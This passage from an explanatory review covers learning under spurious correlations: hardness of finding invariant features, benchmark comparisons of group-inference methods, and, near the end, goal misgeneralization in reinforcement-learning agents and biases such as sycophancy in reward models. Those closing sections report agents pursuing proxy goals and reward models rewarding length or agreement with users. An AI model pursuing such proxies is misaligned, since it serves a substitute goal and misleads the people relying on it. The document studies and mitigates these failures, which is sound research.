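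Even with enough data, finding the invariant features may take too long. Twenty features have about a million possible subsets, and each extra feature doubles that number. A *polynomial-time* method avoids this doubling because its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Zhou and colleagues construct problems that exhaustive search can solve with polynomially many samples, but that no polynomial-time method can solve if a hardness assumption holds. They start with data in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few inputs, and assume that no fast method can find that combination. They then add a spurious feature, which is the label times a constant that differs between environments, plus noise. A fast method for finding the invariant combination would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough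 for this argument.

The result is conditional and worst-case. It is motivated by the *planted clique* problem of finding a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption doesn't follow from the hardness of planted clique, and that their theorem isn't about typical datasets.

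The theorem also shows little about how much harder invariance makes the problem. The added spurious feature is easy to spot because its covariance with the label changes between environments. Finding the predictive combination is hard, but it would be just as hard without the spurious feature. In separate simulations with many nearly invariant features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

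*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers two environments with so much data that all covariances are known exactly. Ordinary linear regression is easy in this setting, but the paper shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. A polynomial-time method for this would prove that P = NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has ruled out.

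The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. The puzzle consists of clauses, and each clause has seven combinations of true and false that satisfy it. Each combination becomes a feature, and the proof adds one extra feature, so a ten-clause puzzle has 71. Gu and colleagues choose the covariances so that a set of features is invariant only if it contains the extra feature and one combination per clause, with no contradictions. Finding an invariant set therefore solves the puzzle. The problem remains hard even if at most one set is invariant and all other sets give clearly different predictions in the two environments.

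This is also a worst case. If the invariant features are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, you can test each feature separately, which takes 20 tests instead of a million. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are also relatively easy, because their spurious signals are simple and shift strongly.

### How many environments are enough?

How different the environments must be depends on where the model has to work. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that training and test environments are random draws from the same population. To keep error below a target in nearly all new environments, they choose the model with the lowest error in its worst training environment, much as GroupDRO does.

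Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), can fail at this. Suppose one model has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 25%.

With T training environments, the share of new environments where the chosen model misses the target is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

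$$\frac{D\log^2 T + \log(1/\delta)}{T}.$$

D is the *domain shattering dimension*, the largest number of environments for which, whatever subset is chosen, some available model does well in that subset and badly in the others. Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound that nearly matches this rate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the share of failures therefore takes twice as many environments.

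In this setting, similar environments are an advantage, because they make D small. This doesn't contradict the separation results, because the goals differ. Here, a model can rely on a spurious feature if the feature works throughout the population. If colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in that population, the guarantee doesn't cover a test environment where it agrees 10% of the time.

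Zheng (2026) argues in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* that the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments, down to a minimum that adding environments can't reduce. The proof has a serious gap because it assumes that one shared model fits the training environments at least as well as separate models fitted to each one, when in fact the separate models fit at least as well as the shared one. For example, if two environments have the same inputs but opposite labels, a shared model is wrong half the time on average however much data it has, but the bound would fall to zero.

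### What can you check about an inferred partition?

You can measure how much an inferred partition separates the features, but not whether it separates the right ones. Zhou and colleagues propose a simple diagnostic. For each feature, they compute its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest, then take the median of these differences across features. For images, they use the internal features of an ERM model. If the median is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments before more examples from similar ones.

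They tested the diagnostic by comparing a low-diversity and a high-diversity version of three datasets.

| Low → high diversity | Diagnostic | ERM, worst group (%) | IRM, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.12 → 0.45 | 54 → 76 | 61 → 84 |
| CelebA | 0.18 → 0.38 | 76 → 89 | 82 → 90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 → 0.42 | 68 → 84 | 74 → 86 |

The diagnostic rises with accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it measures how useful the environments are. The high-diversity versions of CelebA and Waterbirds also remove the spurious bias that the environments share, which makes the task easier for any method. ERM, which ignores environments, improved more than IRM on both datasets. On Coloured MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 7 points even at zero separation, where the environments contain no useful information, so part of IRM's advantage must come from something else.

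The median is also a questionable choice because it can be close to zero when most features are invariant, even if one spurious feature shifts strongly. A high value doesn't guarantee that a partition is correct either, as four ways of splitting Coloured MNIST show. The middle columns give the agreement rates in the two parts.

| Partition | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label | Diagnostic |
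|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 85% / 85% | 75% / 75% | 0 |
| Original environments | 80% / 90% | 75% / 75% | 0.1 |
| By whether colour agrees | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 1 |
| By whether shape agrees | 85% / 85% | 100% / 0% | 1 |

Splitting the data by whether colour predicts the label correctly, as EIIL ideally does, gives a diagnostic value ten times that of the original environments. Splitting by whether shape predicts the label correctly gives an equally high value, but makes the true cause look unstable. The diagnostic can therefore show that a partition is uninformative, but you need outside knowledge to tell a good partition from a harmful one.

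Formal tests of invariance can also be unreliable. In simulations for *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, two natural tests with a nominal false rejection rate of 5% rejected an invariant set 49% and 100% of the time. Even the best design rejected too often.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) studied what an inferred partition needs to work in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*. Their first condition, *falsity exposure*, requires that the relation between the label and any informative function of the spurious features varies between parts. EIIL's split can violate this when there are several spurious features. Suppose one agrees with the label 90% of the time and another 80%, independently given the label. As with colour and shape, the reference model's errors are then exactly the examples where the more reliable feature is wrong. Splitting on those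 errors makes that feature's relation to the label differ between the parts, but the second feature still agrees with the label 80% of the time in both, so the new model can rely on it.

Their second condition, *label balance*, requires the classes to have the same proportions in every part. Zhou's model satisfies this automatically, but inferred partitions often don't. On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found that EIIL produced one part with 2.87 examples of the first class for every example of the second, and another with 0.17.

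A difference in label balance between the parts can make even a true cause look unstable. If label 1 made up 74% of one part of Coloured MNIST and 15% of the other, digits whose shape indicates label 1 would have that label about 90% of the time in the first part and 35% in the second. Label balance, unlike the correctness of a partition, can be checked by counting. Chen and colleagues correct it by reweighting the examples within each part.

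## How close do these methods come to training with true group labels?

On the four most common benchmarks, the best method without group labels matches GroupDRO trained with all the group labels. Most older methods fall well short. On wider collections of datasets the match is less clear, and much of the improvement over ordinary training comes from balancing the classes.

### Three levels of label access

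A fair comparison depends on where each method uses group labels. GroupDRO needs them for every training example. Methods such as Just Train Twice (JTT) train without them but require a validation set with group labels for choosing settings. A few methods need no group labels for training or validation, so the labels are used only to compute the test score. Pezeshki and colleagues sorted their own results and published ones in this way.

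| Group labels in | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | GroupDRO | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| Validation | AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 78.6 |
| Validation | JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 76.2 |
| Validation | EIIL | 78.7 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 73.4 |
| Validation | LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 50.3 | 68.9 |
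| Nowhere | XRM + GroupDRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Nowhere | BAM | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| Nowhere | ERM | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| Nowhere | JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 58.9 |
| Nowhere | LfF | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 42.2 | 56.9 |

(All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. AFR, automatic feature reweighting, trains a network briefly and then refits its last layer with extra weight on the mistakes. BAM, bias amplification, gives each training example its own adjustable variable, which absorbs the spurious correlations that a network learns fast.)

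JTT and LfF do worse than ERM when they have no group labels at all. But JTT depends on labels less than the table suggests. Its label-free scores are identical to those in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, while most of its scores with validation labels come from other experiments. Within Yang's benchmark, JTT averages 67.4% on these datasets with validation labels and 58.9% without. Labels therefore account for about half of the 17-point drop in the table, and differences between the experiments account for the rest.

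BAM's average may also not be comparable with the others. Its CivilComments score is 5.5 points above that of GroupDRO with true labels, possibly because it was computed on different groups. In the last-layer experiments described earlier, scoring CivilComments on four groups instead of sixteen gave about 80%. On the other three datasets, BAM averages 80.0%, compared with 83.1% for XRM and 82.7% for GroupDRO.

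Learning to split (LS) is a third method in the table's last category. It searches for the split of the training data that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. It averages 80.5% on the same three datasets, but one run on Waterbirds took 20 hours, while XRM took 10 minutes on the same hardware. Its Waterbirds result also varied by up to 7 points when Pezeshki and colleagues changed two of its settings.

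### The oracle moves too

GroupDRO with true labels is a reference point that other methods can beat. ProME uses group labels only in validation and averages 87.0% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 82.9% for GroupDRO in the table above. These averages come from different papers, though. Wang and colleagues took the baseline scores in their main comparison from publications with different training protocols, and ProME uses its labelled validation data both to fit a classifier and to choose settings.

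The size of the gap depends a lot on the protocol. With full labels, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.6% in Yang's benchmark, 86.5% in Pezeshki's and 91.4% in the comparison with last-layer retraining. XRM's 88.1% is therefore above the first two results and below the third.

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than group labels. Yang and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, using ERM without group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 49.4% after pretraining on 1.2 million labelled photographs, 69.9% after pretraining on 14 million, and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The last figure is higher than they got by training a standard network using GroupDRO with full group labels. Worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays rose less, from 40.4% to 52.5%.

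### Does XRM beat human labels?

Pezeshki and colleagues also report that GroupDRO averages 78.1% over seven datasets with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human labels. Coloured MNIST accounts for the whole difference, because its original environments don't help GroupDRO discard colour. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.5% for XRM and 80.1% for human labels, which is a tie given the variation between runs.

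The tie depends on how the groups are used. The next table compares four ways of training and leaves out Coloured MNIST. Reweighting gives every group the same total weight, while subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The first column uses class labels in place of the missing group labels.

| Average worst-group accuracy on six datasets (%) | Class labels only | XRM's groups | Human groups |
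|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Subsampling | 68.7 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Reweighting | 69.4 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| GroupDRO | 70.3 | 79.5 | 80.1 |

(ERM uses the groups only to choose its settings.)

Subsampling with XRM's groups does 9 points worse than with human groups on Waterbirds and 27 points worse on CivilComments. Subsampling relies entirely on group sizes, so an inferred group of the wrong size distorts the balance or wastes data. GroupDRO adjusts the group weights during training according to the losses, which probably makes it less sensitive to these errors. Subsampling can also be unstable with human groups. On MultiNLI it averaged 52.4% with a standard deviation of 26 points, so some runs must have failed badly.

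The results are less favourable on DomainBed, a benchmark collection that tests models on an environment absent from training. As in the earlier PACS test, Pezeshki and colleagues trained CORAL with either the true environments or those inferred by XRM. The table lists average accuracy over the test environments, then accuracy on the hardest one.

| Accuracy (%), average / hardest | ERM | CORAL, XRM's environments | CORAL, true environments |
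|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.0 / 64.9 | 77.7 / 66.2 | 77.9 / 65.0 |
| PACS | 83.4 / 72.6 | 83.8 / 77.3 | 85.0 / 77.7 |
| OfficeHome | 65.5 / 52.3 | 67.0 / 53.9 | 67.7 / 53.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.0 / 34.6 | 49.6 / 38.0 | 48.5 / 37.2 |
| DomainNet | 31.7 / 9.3 | 35.9 / 11.6 | 42.0 / 13.3 |

On the first four datasets, true environment labels add only 1.3 points to ERM's average accuracy, so there isn't much of a gap to close. DomainNet is the only dataset where the labels greatly improve average accuracy. They add 10.3 points, of which XRM recovers 4.2. XRM always forms two environments, which may be too few for DomainNet, whose pictures span six styles and 345 classes.

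### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues benchmarked 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. XRM and BAM came later and are not included.

They start from an exact way of splitting up a classifier's probability for a label. Suppose an input consists of core features x_core, which belong to the label, and an attribute a, such as the background. Then

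$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. The second changes when attributes become more or less common or more or less tied to a label, and the third when the classes do. This gives four basic kinds of shift:

- *Spurious correlation*: an attribute goes with a label in training but not at test.
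- *Attribute imbalance*: some attributes are rare in training but not at test.
- *Class imbalance*: some labels are rare in training but not at test.
- *Attribute generalization*: some attributes at test never appeared in training.

When no group labels are available, Yang and colleagues find consistent gains over ERM for spurious correlation and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance, and none for attribute generalization. Half of their datasets combine several kinds of shift, so it is hard to tell what causes a gain on them. The table therefore shows four datasets for which they list only one kind of shift, next to the average over all twelve.

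| Worst-group accuracy (%), no group labels | All 12 | MetaShift (spurious correlation) | MultiNLI (attribute imbalance) | MIMICNotes (class imbalance) | ImageNetBG (attribute generalization) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 45.8 | 72.3 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 70.1 |
| ERM | 49.2 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 24.2 | 76.8 |
| JTT | 51.9 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 77.0 |
| GroupDRO on classes | 55.7 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
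| Class resampling | 56.4 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 77.7 |
| Last layer refitted on class-balanced training data | 58.1 | 83.1 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| Last layer refitted on class-balanced validation data | 58.5 | 81.4 | 63.8 | 67.3 | 74.4 |

(The averages come from the benchmark's tables for individual datasets. Its summary tables give different figures for three datasets, such as 50.1% instead of 0.0% for ERM on one set of X-rays.)

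The MetaShift task is to distinguish cats from dogs when most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The MIMICNotes task is to use notes from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether the patient will die. ImageNetBG tests object recognition in images with swapped backgrounds.

Only the class-imbalance column shows a large gain. On MetaShift, the best method reached 85.1%, three points above ERM. GroupDRO with full labels reached 85.6%, so there was little room for more improvement. The large gains on spurious correlation come from Waterbirds and CelebA, where one class is also much rarer than the other, so part of the apparent progress against spurious features could be progress against class imbalance.

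The most worrying result is on CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays from two sources. About 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. ERM has an average accuracy of 98.3% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. Without group labels, the best worst-group accuracy is 5.4%, from LfF, which classifies only 9.9% of all images correctly. Full group labels help a little, raising the best result to 27.8%, though that method's results vary a lot between runs. The methods without labels come close to those with full labels on this dataset mainly because both perform badly.

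### Simple balancing

Class resampling beats both JTT and LfF on average in the table above, although it only makes the classes equally common. Idrissi and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and the later benchmarks largely support it.

The same holds when group labels are available. The next table averages nine of Yang's datasets, leaving out the three with inconsistent summaries.

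| Average worst-group accuracy on nine datasets (%) | Labels in training and validation | Labels in validation | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| JTT | 67.6 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting | 74.9 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
| GroupDRO | 73.9 | 69.2 | 66.6 |
| DFR (last-layer retraining) | 72.0 | 71.5 | 69.7 |

With full group labels, reweighting the groups did slightly better than GroupDRO in one study and slightly worse in Pezeshki's experiments (78.3% against 80.1%). Neither study gives much reason to prefer GroupDRO, the more complicated method.

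The first column is somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose those models using the test set, to find out how well each method could do. ERM doesn't use group labels during training, so its rise from 62.3% to 64.7% gives a rough estimate of the gain from better selection alone. The best result with full labels is 5.2 points above the best without, and about 2 of those points may be due to selection.

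Balancing the data helps mostly by improving the last layer. When Yang and colleagues balanced the data only for the final classifier, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. Balancing the data only for the features beneath it changed accuracy on these datasets by less than half a point. The pattern reversed under attribute imbalance, where balancing for the features added 1.1 points and balancing for the classifier added none.

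### Choosing a model without group labels

A method that trains without group labels still needs a way to choose its settings. Average validation accuracy is a poor guide, because a model can raise it by relying on the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues recommend *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class the model predicts least accurately. Computing it requires only the ordinary class labels.

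When worst-class accuracy was used to decide when to stop training, worst-group accuracy averaged 2.4 points lower over 12 datasets than when training stopped at the best moment for the test set. The gap was 10.2 points when average accuracy was used instead. Worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 stopping rules on ten of the datasets.

This improvement takes little effort, and I see little reason not to use it. But it works less well on CelebA, where group labels matter a lot. Stopping by worst-class accuracy lowered the score there by 5.0 points, and choosing all the settings that way lowered it more. With the same training procedure, reweighting by class scored 81.5% when Yang and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy and 69.6% when they chose them by worst-class accuracy.

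The likely reason is that blond men make up only about 6% of the blond class. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of blond women and 50% of blond men. Its accuracy on the class is 92.3%. Raising its accuracy on men to 80% adds only 1.8 points, and a model that does slightly better on women and no better on men could score just as high.

XRM avoids this by inferring groups for the validation data as well.

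### When the validation data are biased too

Most benchmarks come with a helpful validation set. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, but it would have only about 14 if it had the same mix of groups as the training set.

Sample size makes a large difference to model selection. Suppose one model correctly classifies 80% of waterbirds on land and another 88%. If the two models' errors are independent, the better model scores higher about 96% of the time with 133 images, but only roughly 72% of the time with 14. Choosing among ten or sixteen settings with a sample that small is largely a matter of chance, even with perfect group labels.

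Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image classifiers with little data and an extremely strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. They conclude that the shortage of minority examples makes model selection and tuning unreliable. In their view, earlier evaluations overestimated how robust the methods are in practice because those evaluations used validation sets with plenty of minority examples.

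One study ran the methods that need group labels, including GroupDRO and DFR, once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy makes a heatmap of the image regions behind each decision and clusters the heatmaps, so a person can label a whole cluster at once. It worked poorly on complex features and very small groups, where automatic labels would be most useful.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no group labels, did best most consistently. It changes each image just enough to flip the model's decision and adds the changed images to the training data. For instance, if the model stops classifying an image as a horse when a watermark is erased, training on the edited image can teach it to ignore watermarks. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent test would be welcome. The study also applied GroupDRO to an already biased model instead of training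 with it from the start, which may have put GroupDRO at a disadvantage. It didn't test XRM, EIIL or JTT, so it doesn't show how well inferred environments work with such small samples.

Delzer and Bender also note that earlier independent benchmarks often gave mixed results, and that ERM did as well as the specialized methods in some of them. Results still seem inconsistent, as the 2025 rerun of EIIL on CelebA showed.

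### What a higher worst-group accuracy costs

Methods with similar worst-group accuracy can differ in average accuracy. On MultiNLI, GroupDRO reached 72.1% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups, close to the 73.4% it reached with human-annotated groups. But its average accuracy was 75.8% with XRM's groups, compared with 80.6% with human-annotated groups and 82.1% for ERM. Relative to ERM, training with XRM's groups raised worst-group accuracy by 4 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.

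Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy tends to fall as worst-class precision rises. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which about one image in ten belongs to the rarer class, shows how this happens.

| CheXpert, no group labels (%) | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.7 | 75.8 |
| Average accuracy | 88.6 | 79.1 |
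| Precision on the worst class | 42.3 | 28.6 |
| Calibration error | 5.0 | 25.6 |

If 100 of 1,000 such X-rays are from the rarer class, these figures imply that ERM finds about 47 of the 100 and raises about 60 false alarms, while DFR finds about 80 and raises about 190. DFR is much better at detecting the rarer class, but more than two thirds of its predictions of that class are wrong. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy (last row) is five times as large for DFR as for ERM. A doctor might still prefer DFR, depending on what happens after a false alarm, but worst-group accuracy alone isn't enough to make that choice.

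### Are human-chosen groups the right yardstick?

Every score in this section uses groups that people defined. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that such groups reflect the annotators' biases and may miss the patterns that mislead a particular model. If so, an inferred partition can be useful without resembling the human one. On PACS, XRM's environments matched the true styles for some classes and not at all for others, but training with them worked almost as well as training with the true styles.

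Human-labelled groups also cover only the shortcuts that somebody thought to record. Evaluation on these groups doesn't measure whether a method stops a model from using an unrecorded shortcut, and a method that swaps one shortcut for another may look like a success. Yang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute can increase its reliance on another, and acknowledge that their benchmark can't detect this because it has only one attribute per dataset.

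The alternatives to human-labelled groups aren't obviously better. A method scored on the groups it inferred could do well by inferring easy ones. Inferred groups also collect mislabelled examples, and a model that classified those correctly would be marked wrong. Human groups at least stay fixed, whatever the method does. A reasonable compromise is to test on several sets of human groups, including some the method's developers never saw.

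### Labels through the back door

A method that runs without group labels can still benefit from them if its designers had them. XRM keeps the settings that change the most training labels. Pezeshki and colleagues support this rule by showing that on Waterbirds the share of changed labels rises with worst-group accuracy, which they needed group labels to measure. This is a legitimate way to design a method, and the rule also worked on other datasets. But those datasets are mostly familiar, and someone with a new dataset can't check whether the relationship holds there without group labels.

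The data splits can also leak group information. In Yang's benchmark, refitting the last layer without group labels gave 89.0% on Waterbirds when it used class-balanced validation data, but 76.3% when it used class-balanced training data. Balancing the classes in that validation set also balances the groups, so whoever built the split had already used the group labels. On CelebA, whose validation set isn't balanced in this way, refitting on validation data gave 73.7% and refitting on training data gave 69.6%.

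The choice of benchmarks may be the largest leak of information about which feature to ignore. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the standard Coloured MNIST, a network should ignore the feature it learns most easily. A method that always discards the easy feature will therefore do well on them, but the training data didn't supply that rule. The impossibility theorem implies that the missing information must come from outside the data, and here it comes from the researchers who chose the benchmarks. In the four versions of Coloured MNIST described earlier, the easy feature was the right one to use in two, and XRM beat ERM on two versions and lost to it on the other two.

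## Does finding unknown spurious cues help against goal misgeneralization?

Finding unknown spurious cues can help if training includes some situations where the intended goal and its substitute call for different actions, and if the reward is correct in those situations. If the two goals always call for the same actions in training, the agent's experience fits both equally well, and choosing the right one requires information from outside the training data.

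*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which people give the system a goal that is an imperfect version of what they want. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback during training can be entirely correct. The word "goal" describes behaviour here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

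### The coin and the anti-expert

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only touching the coin earned a reward. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right end and mostly ignored the coin.

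Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. But so little randomization isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese placed anywhere within a region around one corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

An agent can also learn more than one substitute goal. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, but the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned something closer to reaching the wall.

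Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training, it often had a partner bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its past reward, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

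### How far the analogy goes

These failures resemble a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature, and the terms match up fairly well.

| Classification | Reinforcement learning | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Reward | 10 for touching the coin |
| Invariant feature | Intended goal | Reach the coin |
| Spurious feature | Proxy goal | Reach the right end |
| Pooled data | Training levels | Levels with no record of how the coin was placed |
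| Minority examples | Levels that separate the goals | Coin away from the right end |

Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest that learning invariant predictors across varied environments might help an agent learn what really causes its reward.

The impossibility argument also applies when the goals always coincide. Suppose one designer rewards touching the coin and another rewards reaching the right end. If the coin is always at the right end, both designers' agents get the same rewards for the same actions, so the same algorithm produces the same agent for both. A second maze experiment closely resembles the shape-and-colour example. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things.

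Unlike a classifier, which has to give each image one label, an agent may be able to satisfy both possible goals by fetching the coin and going to the right end.

Levels that separate the goals are also more informative in CoinRun than minority examples are in Coloured MNIST. Label noise in Coloured MNIST makes colour a better predictor than digit shape, whereas CoinRun's reward has no such noise. If even a few levels separate the goals, an agent that seeks the coin gets more reward than one that runs right, but such levels may be too rare to affect training much.

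The agent's problem is also harder because its actions determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier's training set stays fixed. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the trees died out permanently. No fixed partition of the data could have prepared the agent for this, because the situations that would have revealed the problem didn't exist until it was skilled enough to cause them.

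An agent's errors are also harder to identify than an image classifier's. Just Train Twice can list the images a first model gets wrong, but a low score on a game level could mean that the agent pursued the wrong goal or that the level was hard or unsolvable.

Many methods assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals to be easier to learn too, partly because they often provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. But this is only a tendency, and if the designer of the second maze had wanted the agent to seek yellow things, a method that discards the easy cue would have taught it the wrong goal.

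### Concept extrapolation on CoinRun

*Concept extrapolation* means safely extending a concept or goal that a system learned in one setting to new ones. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *CoinRun*, on the case where the coin is always at the right end in training. Their algorithm, which was proprietary at the time, shares the name ACE and some of its authors with the classifier method described earlier.

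The agent first trained normally. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to "reach the right end" and "get the coin". A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. In another version, a person chose between the candidates by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each, and the agent trained further on the chosen reward.

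| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights, no training | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. Ordinary training raised that rate by less than 4 points, while ACE raised it by 10 points without human help and 16 with it. The ACE agent also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent left behind.

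The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without a score for an agent trained on randomly placed coins, it's hard to tell how many of those misses come from the wrong goal rather than a lack of skill. The method also needs access to levels like those in the test. Still, the paper shows that a single human choice can be enough once the right candidates are available, as DivDis did for classifiers.

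### Minimax regret: seeking out the revealing levels

If revealing levels exist but are rare, another approach is to find them and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. For an agent π on level θ, with V the expected total reward (later rewards count for less),

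$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce its regret on them. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary can move the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

Two theorems explain why this should work better than ordinary training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training levels have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can produce that mouse. It will then fail when most levels have the cheese elsewhere. But if a mouse's regret is at most 0.01 on every level, its average regret is also at most 0.01 on any mixture of those levels. This target is achievable in principle, because an agent that sees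 the whole level could have zero regret on every level.

In practice, the results depended on how well the adversary could search. Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two of the three maze games, and about 1% in the third. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest of these methods, which edits high-regret levels to make similar ones and is given the exact best score, worked in all three games even when only 0.001% of the original levels were revealing. With no revealing levels to start from, it could succeed only if its edits could create some.

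The exact best score is unrealistic to know in most tasks, so the more practical version estimates regret using the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and only the chests earn reward. Training levels had many chests and few keys, while the revealing levels had many keys and few chests. The agent rarely scored well on the revealing levels by chance, so their estimated regret was too low, and the editing method did worse than random sampling.

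The regret-based method has a clear advantage over environment inference because it gets the true reward on every level its adversary selects, whereas EIIL relies on a reference model's errors. It should therefore work whether the intended goal is easy or hard to learn. But that reward must be reliable even in rare situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be.

### Spurious cues in reward models

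For language models, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model then trains to get high scores. The analogy is closest when training the reward model, because that step is ordinary supervised learning, with labels and errors for individual examples.

Reward models often rely on spurious cues. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreement with the user), as well as new biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of answers. The direction of a bias can change with the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that baseline reward models clearly favoured *shorter* answers on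 mathematical reasoning.

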